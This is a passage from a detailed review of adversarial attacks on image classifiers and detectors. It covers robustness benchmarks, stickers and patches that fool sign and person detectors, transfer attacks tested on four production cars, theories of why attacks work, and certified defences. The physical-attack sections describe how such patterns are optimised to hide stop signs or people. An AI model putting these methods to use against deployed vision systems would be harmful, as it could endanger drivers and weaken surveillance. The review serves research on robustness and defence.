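| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' method fell by less than two percentage points from the 45.8% they reported, a good result for a defence tested with later attacks. Four other published defences in the table have a robust accuracy below 2%.

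Robust accuracy can still be overestimated, even at the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, adds layers to an already robust network to remove small variations in its features. With these layers, Bartoldson and colleagues' network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. An attack that treated the new layers as if they passed their input through unchanged, a technique Athalye and colleagues had used in 2018, lowered this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% that the network scores without MeanSparse. On another network, MeanSparse appeared to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the better attack lowered it to 68.94%.

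More defences have failed since. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews findings from 2025 that "purification", which uses an image generator to clean up a picture before classifying it, fails once the attacker computes the gradient correctly. It also describes an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A defence that scores well against AutoAttack therefore still needs testing with attacks designed for it before anyone relies on it.

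Progress on the leaderboard has slowed or moved elsewhere. In July, Bunzel (2026) noted in *VanillaBench* that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024. The top entry in the ImageNet table, where the budget is 4/255, is a Swin transformer with a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. It uses MeanSparse, so its robust accuracy may also be too high. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a better result that is not in the table, from a large vision transformer trained on web images that beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points.

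### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with earlier robust networks, which hides what a user gives up by choosing a robust network over an ordinary one. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of all 186 robust models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Test and budget | Average robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost, against a similar design | Clean accuracy lost, against the best ordinary model |
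|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit on total change | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |

The comparison with similar designs is fairer, because the best ordinary models may also be larger or have more training data, but it is still approximate. For about half the models, nobody had published the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same design, so Bunzel used a related design. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points. On ImageNet every match is exact, but the ordinary accuracies come from the original training recipes. A modern recipe added more than four points to ResNet-50's accuracy, so the real loss on ImageNet may be larger.

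The loss has shrunk over time. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024.

### How far scale can go

Larger networks and more data account for much of the progress on CIFAR-10. The dataset has only 50,000 training images, so researchers add synthetic ones from image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million for their best network. They also trained many networks of different sizes, on different amounts and qualities of synthetic data, and fitted formulas to the results. In the simplest case,

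loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are fitted constants. More weights and data shrink the first two terms but leave E, so accuracy levels off. The fit predicts a limit of about 90% robust accuracy. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

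To find out what might cause this limit, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. On average they got about 64% right, about 25 percentage points lower than on the same images before the attack. If people classified the other 7,371 test images perfectly, human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

The team judged that 727 of the 2,629 images no longer fit their original labels. Some had become unclear, and others clearly showed a different class, such as a horse that now looked like another animal. Excluding these images raises the network's score to 79.5% and the human score to 96.5%. A change of 8/255 can therefore alter what a person sees in a picture only 32 pixels wide, and part of the gap between 73.7% and 100% comes from test labels that no longer fit.

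The close agreement between the predicted limit and the human score rests on only three people, who knew the purpose of the study, and on extrapolating the formula far beyond the networks that the team trained. Because the attacks targeted the network, the experiment does not show how people would do against attacks designed for them. The network's remaining errors are better established. Even without the doubtful images, it gets about one attacked image in five wrong, and the people got most of those right.

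### Detectors and segmenters

The same formulas work for detection and segmentation if L is the detector's or segmenter's loss. An attacker can try to lower a detector's confidence in a real object's boxes below the threshold, so that the object disappears from the output, or raise its confidence in boxes on empty background. A segmenter's loss is a sum over pixels, so one perturbation can change the labels of many pixels. For these tasks, researchers report mAP or mIoU under attack instead of robust accuracy.

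To hide an object from a detector, an attack must suppress every box that shows it, but a single perturbation can act on all those boxes at once. The SemSegBench tests showed that segmenters are also highly vulnerable.

### Do real attackers change pixels?

Critics of this research argue that few real attackers would work this way. Someone in front of a car's camera cannot set its pixel values one by one, and is more likely to use a printed patch. Someone who can change the image file could often replace the picture altogether. Even an attacker who wants the picture to look normal to people has no reason to stay within a limit of 8/255, and could rotate, recolour or compress it instead.

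The limit matters because a model that resists one kind of change may not resist others. Talluri cites a 2023 study that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack. When the attacker could choose the most damaging kind, the models did worse than random guessing. Talluri notes that nobody has done field studies of attacks on systems in use, so how often these attacks happen is unknown. Tiny changes make most sense when an attacker uploads files that software screens, since the uploader controls every pixel and may want human viewers to notice nothing.

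The main reply is that worst-case tests reveal what a network relies on, even if nobody attacks it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that looks convincing only from the usual viewpoints. If a change that no person can see switches the network's label from panda to gibbon, the network cannot be recognising pandas as people do. This is a good reason to study attacks, but a weaker reason to use robust accuracy to predict ordinary failures. Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between effective robustness to adversarial perturbations and effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

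Whether to deploy a robust network depends partly on how many attacks it will face. If an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, the robust one makes fewer errors overall only when the share of attacked images is above

clean accuracy lost / (clean accuracy lost + robust accuracy)

With Bunzel's averages for ImageNet, this is 8.5 / (8.5 + 46.7), or about 15%. For Bartoldson and colleagues' network, compared with the ordinary one on RobustBench, it is about 1.5%. Few systems are likely to face attacks on 15% of their images, but counting errors equally can be misleading because attackers choose the images where a mistake helps them most. Accepting one forged identity at a border gate could do more harm than wrongly sending many travellers to a human officer.

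## Physical attacks and tests on production cars

Someone without access to a car's software can still change what its camera sees, for example by putting stickers on a road sign. Printed patterns have fooled many networks in staged tests, but most of the published attacks that researchers tried on four production cars had no effect.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

A software attack sets every pixel exactly, but a printed pattern reaches the network through a printer and a camera. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the difficulties this causes. The distance, angle and light change as the car moves, and the attacker can't control the background. Printers can't reproduce every colour. Cameras miss very faint changes, so the pattern has to be visible. The team made theirs look like graffiti, which people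 tend to ignore.

The usual solution is to optimise one pattern over many simulated views. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this method, called expectation over transformation, and used it to make 3D-printed objects that fooled classifiers from many viewpoints. A program simulates views t of the object x at different sizes, angles and brightness levels, and looks for a change δ that works well on average:

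minimise over δ: average over views t of L(t(x + δ), the attacker's label)

where L is the network's loss for the label that the attacker wants. Many methods add penalties for unprintable colours and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) tested how much each part of the patch-making method helps by placing patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes and viewing them from many positions. Patches made without simulated views hardly worked once the camera moved. Most of the benefit came from simulating changes of size, rotation and perspective. Simulating only blur and noise barely helped, and the penalties made little difference.

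### Stickers on stop signs

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. They used the classifier's weights to design the stickers. They photographed the sign from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. For a driving test, they filmed it with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame.

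| Classifier | Read as the chosen speed limit, still camera | Read as the chosen speed limit, moving car |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Trained mostly on German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The team cropped each image to the sign by hand. In a later test with random crops that contained most of the sign, the success rates fell to 70% and 60%, although the classifiers still gave some wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time.

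A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, and it sees the sign many times as it approaches. Lu, Sibai and colleagues made this argument in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), shortly before the stickers appeared. They printed stop signs with perturbations computed against YOLO. For one multi-step attack, YOLO detected the altered signs 45% as often as clean ones from half a metre, but 96% as often from 1.5 metres. When the team drove towards larger prints, YOLO labelled one altered sign "sports ball" in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They concluded that a simple majority vote over recent frames would usually give the right answer.

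The group then replied directly to the sticker experiment in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos, and both detectors found the altered signs about as well as clean ones. They argued that close cropping had removed much of the variation in size and position that a detector has to handle.

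Neither result showed that detectors were safe, because the first attacks were not optimised over many views and the stickers were designed to fool classifiers. By December, three of the four authors had found a method that fooled both detectors in software and also worked on physical objects (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*).

### Patches and clothing that hide people

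People are harder to hide than stop signs, because their shapes, poses and clothes vary. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) used photographs of many people to optimise a patch about 40 cm square that lowers YOLOv2's confidence. When they pasted it digitally onto test photographs, the detector found only 26.46% of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise it found 87.14%, so most of the effect came from the pattern and not from covering part of the body. Another version, optimised to lower the score for the class "person" as well, resembled a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one.

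Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch. They report that it worked well if held in the right position, but they give no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN.

Other researchers have since proposed defences, such as masking suspicious parts of the image or limiting unusually strong feature values. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, found that one of these defences helped against a patch of the usual size but gave no protection when the patch was 1.5 times as wide. They then printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers, which cover much more of the body. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. An attack on a frame counted as successful if the detector produced no "person" box with both a confidence and an IoU above 0.5.

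The clothes succeeded in 96.06% of frames against an undefended Faster R-CNN and in more than 64% against each of nine defended versions. The team designed the pattern using defended detectors, so the result applies to an attacker who knows which defences to expect.

### Digital success and printed success

Pasting a patch into a photograph is much easier than printing it, but can give misleading results. Yuan and Zhang tested a vision transformer by attaching printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop, and photographing them from many positions. They compared the results with predictions from pasting the same patches digitally, with their shapes adjusted for each view.

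| Distance and angle | Success when printed | Success predicted digitally |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, less than 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m, 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| 3 m or more, less than 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% |
| All views | 45.3% | 51.7% |

The overall prediction looks reasonable only because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Placing the patch in a 3D reconstruction of the scene gave a better overall prediction of 46.0% and correctly predicted almost no success in close, steep views, but its predictions beyond 3 metres were much too high.

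The patch that works best in digital tests may not work best when printed. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) compared a patch on a car's roof with strips on the ground around the car. In digital tests, the strips reduced the detector's confidence by 85.5% on average and the roof patch by 72.6%. In tests with printed patches on a side street, the roof patch reduced confidence by 66% to 80%, compared with 57% and 25% for the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that the roof patch did better because it moves with the car, while the strips depend on careful placement.

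However, the roof patch was already slightly more effective than the strips in the digital tests, if judged by mAP. It cut mAP from 56.2% to 6.0%, while the strips cut it to 7.5%. The printed results may also not be new, since their table cites an earlier paper, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021).

Some papers report success with printed patches but give no measurements. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch optimised on two detectors and tested digitally on a third, SSD. SSD's mAP was 32.1% with the patch and 56.9% with a plain grey patch covering the same area. The paper also reports high success rates for the printed patch, but shows only example pictures.

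### Published attacks on four production cars

Even testing a printed attack on a research detector leaves out the rest of the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the sign-recognition systems of four recent car models, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They list five candidate models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but do not say which four they tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

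Car makers keep their networks secret, so Wang and colleagues used transfer attacks, which are designed on one network and used against another. They chose three published attacks that had been reported to work this way. Every attack was meant to hide a sign. They computed each pattern once on YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which gave 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations. For each combination, they drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

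In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, it worked all three times, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 2/30, or 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The rates reported in those papers were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, was one of the two that succeeded.

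The gap between 6.67% and 51.6% is partly due to measurement, because the earlier work generally averaged over video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted whole approaches to a sign. They also had to rebuild the attacks because none of the original teams had published its code. Three runs per combination give only a rough estimate, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight.

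### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for the low success rate. They displayed a sign in front of each parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign because they store a detected sign until they pass its location, whereas ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within three seconds.

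A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise a real sign only once, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to succeed at every look. An attacker who wants to fake a sign has to succeed only once. Suppose a car takes 20 independent looks and the attack has a 90% chance of success at each:

chance of hiding a sign = 0.9²⁰ = 0.12

chance of faking a sign = 1 − 0.1²⁰ ≈ 1

Even a fake sign with a 10% chance at each look would succeed 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰).

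Real video frames are correlated, so hiding a sign is easier, and faking one is less certain to succeed, than the calculation suggests. If all 20 looks always gave the same result, both attacks would succeed 90% of the time.

Wang and colleagues made a similar calculation from measurements on research detectors, multiplying the success rates over successive stretches of road. In one test, an attack that used the detector's weights hid a stop sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8%, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6%. For another published method, the estimates were 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for faking one. These estimates also treat the stretches as independent. The team did not try fake signs on the production cars.

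Memory can't explain all of the results, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled does remember signs. The low speed may also have protected the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to drive 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so it has far fewer chances to recognise a sign at the higher speed.

### From staged tests to real attacks

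The experiments show that physical attacks are feasible, at least under the conditions tested. Two attacks worked every time against one production car, even though the researchers had no access to its neural network. These results justified warning the manufacturer, which the researchers did. However, the test measured only what the car displayed and not whether it stopped, and a driver could still see the sign.

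An attacker could more simply remove or cover a stop sign, but that would affect human drivers as well as driving software. With a printed pattern, people still see a stop sign and may not report it, so the pattern would be most dangerous for a vehicle that relies on its camera with nobody watching the road.

Staged tests can't show how often such attacks happen on public roads. Measuring that would take field studies of the kind Talluri found missing, such as studies that match inspections of altered signs with recordings from cars that misread them. Attacks could also be hard to recognise, since a pattern like Eykholt and colleagues' looks like ordinary graffiti. A lack of reported cases would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has tried.

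## Mathematical explanations and provable guarantees

Researchers have tried to explain mathematically why changes too small to see can cause a network to make mistakes, and to prove that such changes cannot alter some predictions. Each explanation accounts for part of the evidence, but most of the theorems behind these explanations concern artificial data much simpler than photographs. The proofs that predictions will not change apply to real networks and images, but only for a narrow range of changes.

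### Many small changes add up

The simplest explanation, from Goodfellow and colleagues, does not even need a deep network. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker changes every value by ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the average size of a weight is m, the score shifts by

ε × m × n

A colour image of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a linear classifier's weights have an average size of 0.01, and every value changes by 1/255 (the smallest step on the usual brightness scale) in the direction that lowers the correct class's score, the score falls by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 5.9. With two classes, that is enough to turn 95% confidence in the right answer into 95% confidence in the wrong one.

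If the signs of the changes are random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of n. For weights of equal size, this shift is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255 = 0.015, or about 390 times smaller. Random noise therefore does much less damage than an attack of the same size.

The argument is exact for a purely linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range.

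Deep networks are not linear, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity, using the fact that many networks consist of regions within which they are exactly linear. It reports that the one-step attack passes through more non-linearity than a step in a random direction. Small changes can still add up in a function that is only roughly linear, but the linearity argument can't be the full explanation. It also doesn't explain why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network, unlike a linear one, can represent a function that resists small changes, but ordinary training does nothing to encourage this.

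### Fragile features

Training may produce these weights because they are useful. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use any pattern that helps to predict the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. They define a feature f as any number computed from the image x. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to average zero:

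- f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero
- f is robustly useful if the average of y × f(x + δ) stays above zero when an attacker picks the worst δ within the budget for every image

A fragile feature is useful but not robustly useful. An attack reverses such features and leaves the ones that people see almost unchanged.

To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures that look mislabelled.

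1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network answer "cat".
3. Label the altered picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on such pictures only, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should do no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The other dataset, Restricted ImageNet, has fewer and broader classes than ImageNet.

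| Labels of the training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New class fixed by the old one (every dog becomes a cat) | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing. In that training set, the shape of a dog always comes with the label "cat", so a network that had learned from visible shapes would call real dogs cats. The network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the perturbations. The result with random labels is slightly less convincing, because Gabriel Goh found that visible features can carry a little information about those labels.

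Fragile features also help explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool a ResNet-50, the designs that learned most from these pictures were also the ones most often fooled by attacks made against a ResNet-50.

They accept that fragile features are not the only cause. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and a new network could not learn to classify from them. Still, the evidence for fragile features comes from real photographs, which makes it stronger than the evidence for most alternatives.

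### A proved conflict with accuracy

If a network gets part of its accuracy from fragile features, it should be less accurate without them. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for an artificial dataset. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each equal to the label times a small number η, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

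With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each one is almost useless alone, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. The same attacker can't reverse the strong feature, because that would take a change of more than 1.

Now suppose a classifier is 99% accurate without an attack. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples, and the classifier's 1% of errors can cover at most a fifth of them. In the rest, it must side with the weak features against the strong one. The attacker then takes an example in which the strong feature is right and reverses the weak ones. The classifier can't distinguish this from an example in which the strong feature is wrong, so it sides with the weak features at least four times in five,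 and is now mistaken. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general,

robust accuracy ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × ordinary error

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

The proof assumes that no cue is both robust and almost perfectly reliable. Photographs probably do contain such cues, since people can recognise most objects in them despite tiny changes. The theorem therefore does not show that robust networks must be less accurate on photographs. In practice, they nearly always are. In Bunzel's comparison of similar designs, only two robust networks beat their ordinary counterparts on clean images, each by 0.4 points. The lower accuracy of the others fits the theorem, but a shortage of training data could also cause it.

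### More data or larger networks

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied how many examples a classifier needs. In their main model, the two classes form overlapping round clouds of points in d dimensions. A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows in proportion to

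ε² × √d

and no learning method can do much better. Doubling the side of an image quadruples d, so it doubles the number of examples needed. CIFAR-10 shows a similar pattern. A network trained on attacked images learned to classify nearly all of them, but got only 47% of attacked test images right.

The result depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, where every pixel is black or white, rounding each attacked pixel back to black or white removes the need for extra examples. This helps to explain why defences do so well on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white. However, rounding would destroy much of the detail in a colour photograph.

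The extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into wrong predictions and predictions that change under attack, and the second part can be measured without labels. But more data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers, as Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove for artificial datasets like Schmidt's in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*. Similarly, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training on real images sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many.

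Size may matter as well. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a small network cannot fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. With n training images of d values each, and p weights, L must be at least about

√(n × d / p)

A network with as many weights as training images can fit the labels, but its Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit change in the input, would be at least about √150,528 ≈ 388 for ImageNet photographs with 150,528 pixel values each. Reducing L to about 1 takes n × d weights, where n is the number of training images and d is the number of pixel values per image.

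The theorem applies only if the labels contain some noise and the network fits them more closely than the noise justifies, so stopping the training early can avoid the conclusion. The images must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means roughly that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most of them. This is hard to check for photographs. Without this condition, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves only a lower limit of about √(n / p), which no longer requires d times as many weights. The original proof uses squared errors, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites a recent extension to common classification losses.

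Bubeck and Sellke also make what they call a "highly speculative" estimate for real images. Because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests, Bubeck and Sellke reduce d by a factor of about 100 and conclude that a robust ImageNet network needs 10 to 100 billion weights. The robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Their calculation uses all 14 million ImageNet images, but most robust networks train on the 1.2 million images of the yearly challenge, for which the same reasoning gives about a tenth as many weights. The theorem gives only a minimum, so a network of that size might still not be robust.

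### Recent theories

Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples. They propose superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has separate channels for, so the features overlap and a small change to one disturbs others. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed superposition. In a ResNet-18, they tested only the second effect and found that adversarial training changed superposition. This leaves open whether reducing superposition would make a real network more robust.

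*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead attributes adversarial examples to the sets of images that a network assigns to each class, which vary in far too many directions. It also reviews an older theory that attacks work by pushing an image away from anything that resembles the training data. That theory can't explain every adversarial example, because earlier researchers found some among realistic images.

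### Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

Strides and pooling cause another weakness, even without an attacker. With a stride of 1, the feature map shifts with the object. A larger stride skips positions, which causes aliasing. How details finer than the spacing appear in the feature map then depends on which positions the stride keeps.

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example with one row of pixels. Max pooling takes the larger of each pixel and its right-hand neighbour, then keeps every second result. (The row wraps around at the end.)

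```
pixels              0  0  1  1  0  0  1  1
larger of each two  0  1  1  1  0  1  1  1
keep odd places     0     1     0     1
keep even places       1     1     1     1
```

Shifting the image by one pixel has the same effect as sampling the even positions instead of the odd ones. The average output rises from 0.5 to 1, although the image content is the same.

Zhang's remedy is to blur the row before skipping positions. If each value becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the values at the odd positions are 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 1, and the four at the even positions are all 0.75. The average is now 0.75 in both cases.

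Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured the problem on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. When they cropped the pictures as in training and moved the crop by one pixel, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 changed their top answer 5% to 14% of the time. When they shrank the pictures and placed them on a larger black background, the rate reached about 30% for some networks. Training on randomly shifted crops had made the networks stable on pictures that resembled the training images, but not on unusual ones, such as a dog photographed from far away.

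Zhang's strongest filter raised the chance that a ResNet-50 classifies two shifted versions of a picture the same way from 89.2% to 91.3%, and raised its accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0%. But when Azulay and Weiss tested networks with this filter on small pictures against a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the classification about 15% of the time.

They blame the non-linear steps, which can create new fine detail after the blur. In one of their examples, a blurred spot gives the values 0, 4, 4, 0 in one position and 1, 6, 1, 0 after a one-pixel shift. Both sets add up to 8. If the next step sets everything below 5 to zero, the sums become 0 and 6.

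A network that never skips positions avoids the problem. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10 with no loss of accuracy, but on large images it would need too much computation. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) keeps the skipping but chooses which positions to keep based on their values, so the kept positions move with the picture. This gives perfect stability for whole-pixel shifts when pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other. That result does not cover the movement of a real camera, which also shifts the image by fractions of a pixel and brings new scenery into view.

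Vision transformers have the same weakness. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that the transformer XCiT-Nano classifies 70.4% of pictures correctly, but only 50.9% correctly at every whole-pixel shift tested. A redesigned version scores 70.5% and 69.9%. With the adaptive choice of positions, the transformer always kept its answer for whole-pixel shifts, but only 87.5% of the time for half-pixel shifts.

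In video from a car's camera, such shifts occur in almost every frame. They can make a detector's output flicker, but they also mean that an object missed in one frame may be found in the next.

### Proofs by adding noise

Attacks give only an upper limit on robust accuracy, while proofs give a lower limit, called certified accuracy. This is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within the budget alters the classification.

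For large networks, the main method is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of an image, add different random noise to each, and run the network on all of them. The final answer is the most common class. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change if the total change to the image is smaller than

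R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. Total change means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The proof is based on the worst network that would still give these probabilities. With two classes, this network has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attacker's change, 1.28σ away from the image. Moving the image 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 towards the boundary lowers the probability of the right class to 50%. Since the proof covers this worst case, it works for any network, however large.

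Within a radius of 0.64, an attacker can change one value by 163 steps out of 255, 1,000 values by 5 steps each, or all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by less than half a step each. Attacks on ImageNet are usually allowed to change every value by up to 4/255, which corresponds to a radius of 6.1.

Larger guarantees need more noise, which makes the network less accurate. Cohen and colleagues reached these results on ImageNet:

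| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

They also need more copies. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the method estimates a lower limit from the sample, and the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, then p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. A radius of 2 would take about 218,000 copies, all with the same answer. A car's computer can't process that many copies of each video frame. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from replacing much of the sampling with a formula.

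Certified accuracy has improved since 2019 but is still low. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5. On chest X-rays, it reports between 41.4% and 61.9%, depending on the radius and the noise. These figures may not be comparable with Cohen's. The paper also reports 5.4% on ImageNet at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.25. Cohen's formula would need about 10¹⁶ copies of each image to certify that radius with that much noise, so the paper must derive its guarantees differently. According to *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026), methods that use diffusion models (a kind of image generator) still lead on ImageNet, but they take 9 to 12 times as long as the paper's own method.

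### Proofs by tracking ranges

Bound propagation works on the network itself and needs no random noise. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget, then works out the range of every value in the next layer, and so on up to the class scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no change within the budget can alter the answer.

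Suppose two pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.4, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.1. If a filter subtracts the second from the first, its output lies between 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 and 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. These limits are exact, but they become too wide in later layers. If two filters compute this same difference and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0. A program that tracks only ranges gets −0.4 to 0.4, because it ignores that the two outputs are always equal. After many layers, the ranges can be so wide that the program cannot prove the network is robust, even if it is.

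More careful methods keep track of some of these links between values. Exact methods find a harmful change whenever one exists, but Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Researchers can also train networks to keep the ranges narrow, but this still works mainly at a small scale. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), like other recent work, uses a seven-layer convolutional network, and its largest dataset is TinyImageNet, with a budget of 1/255.

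### Changes outside the proof

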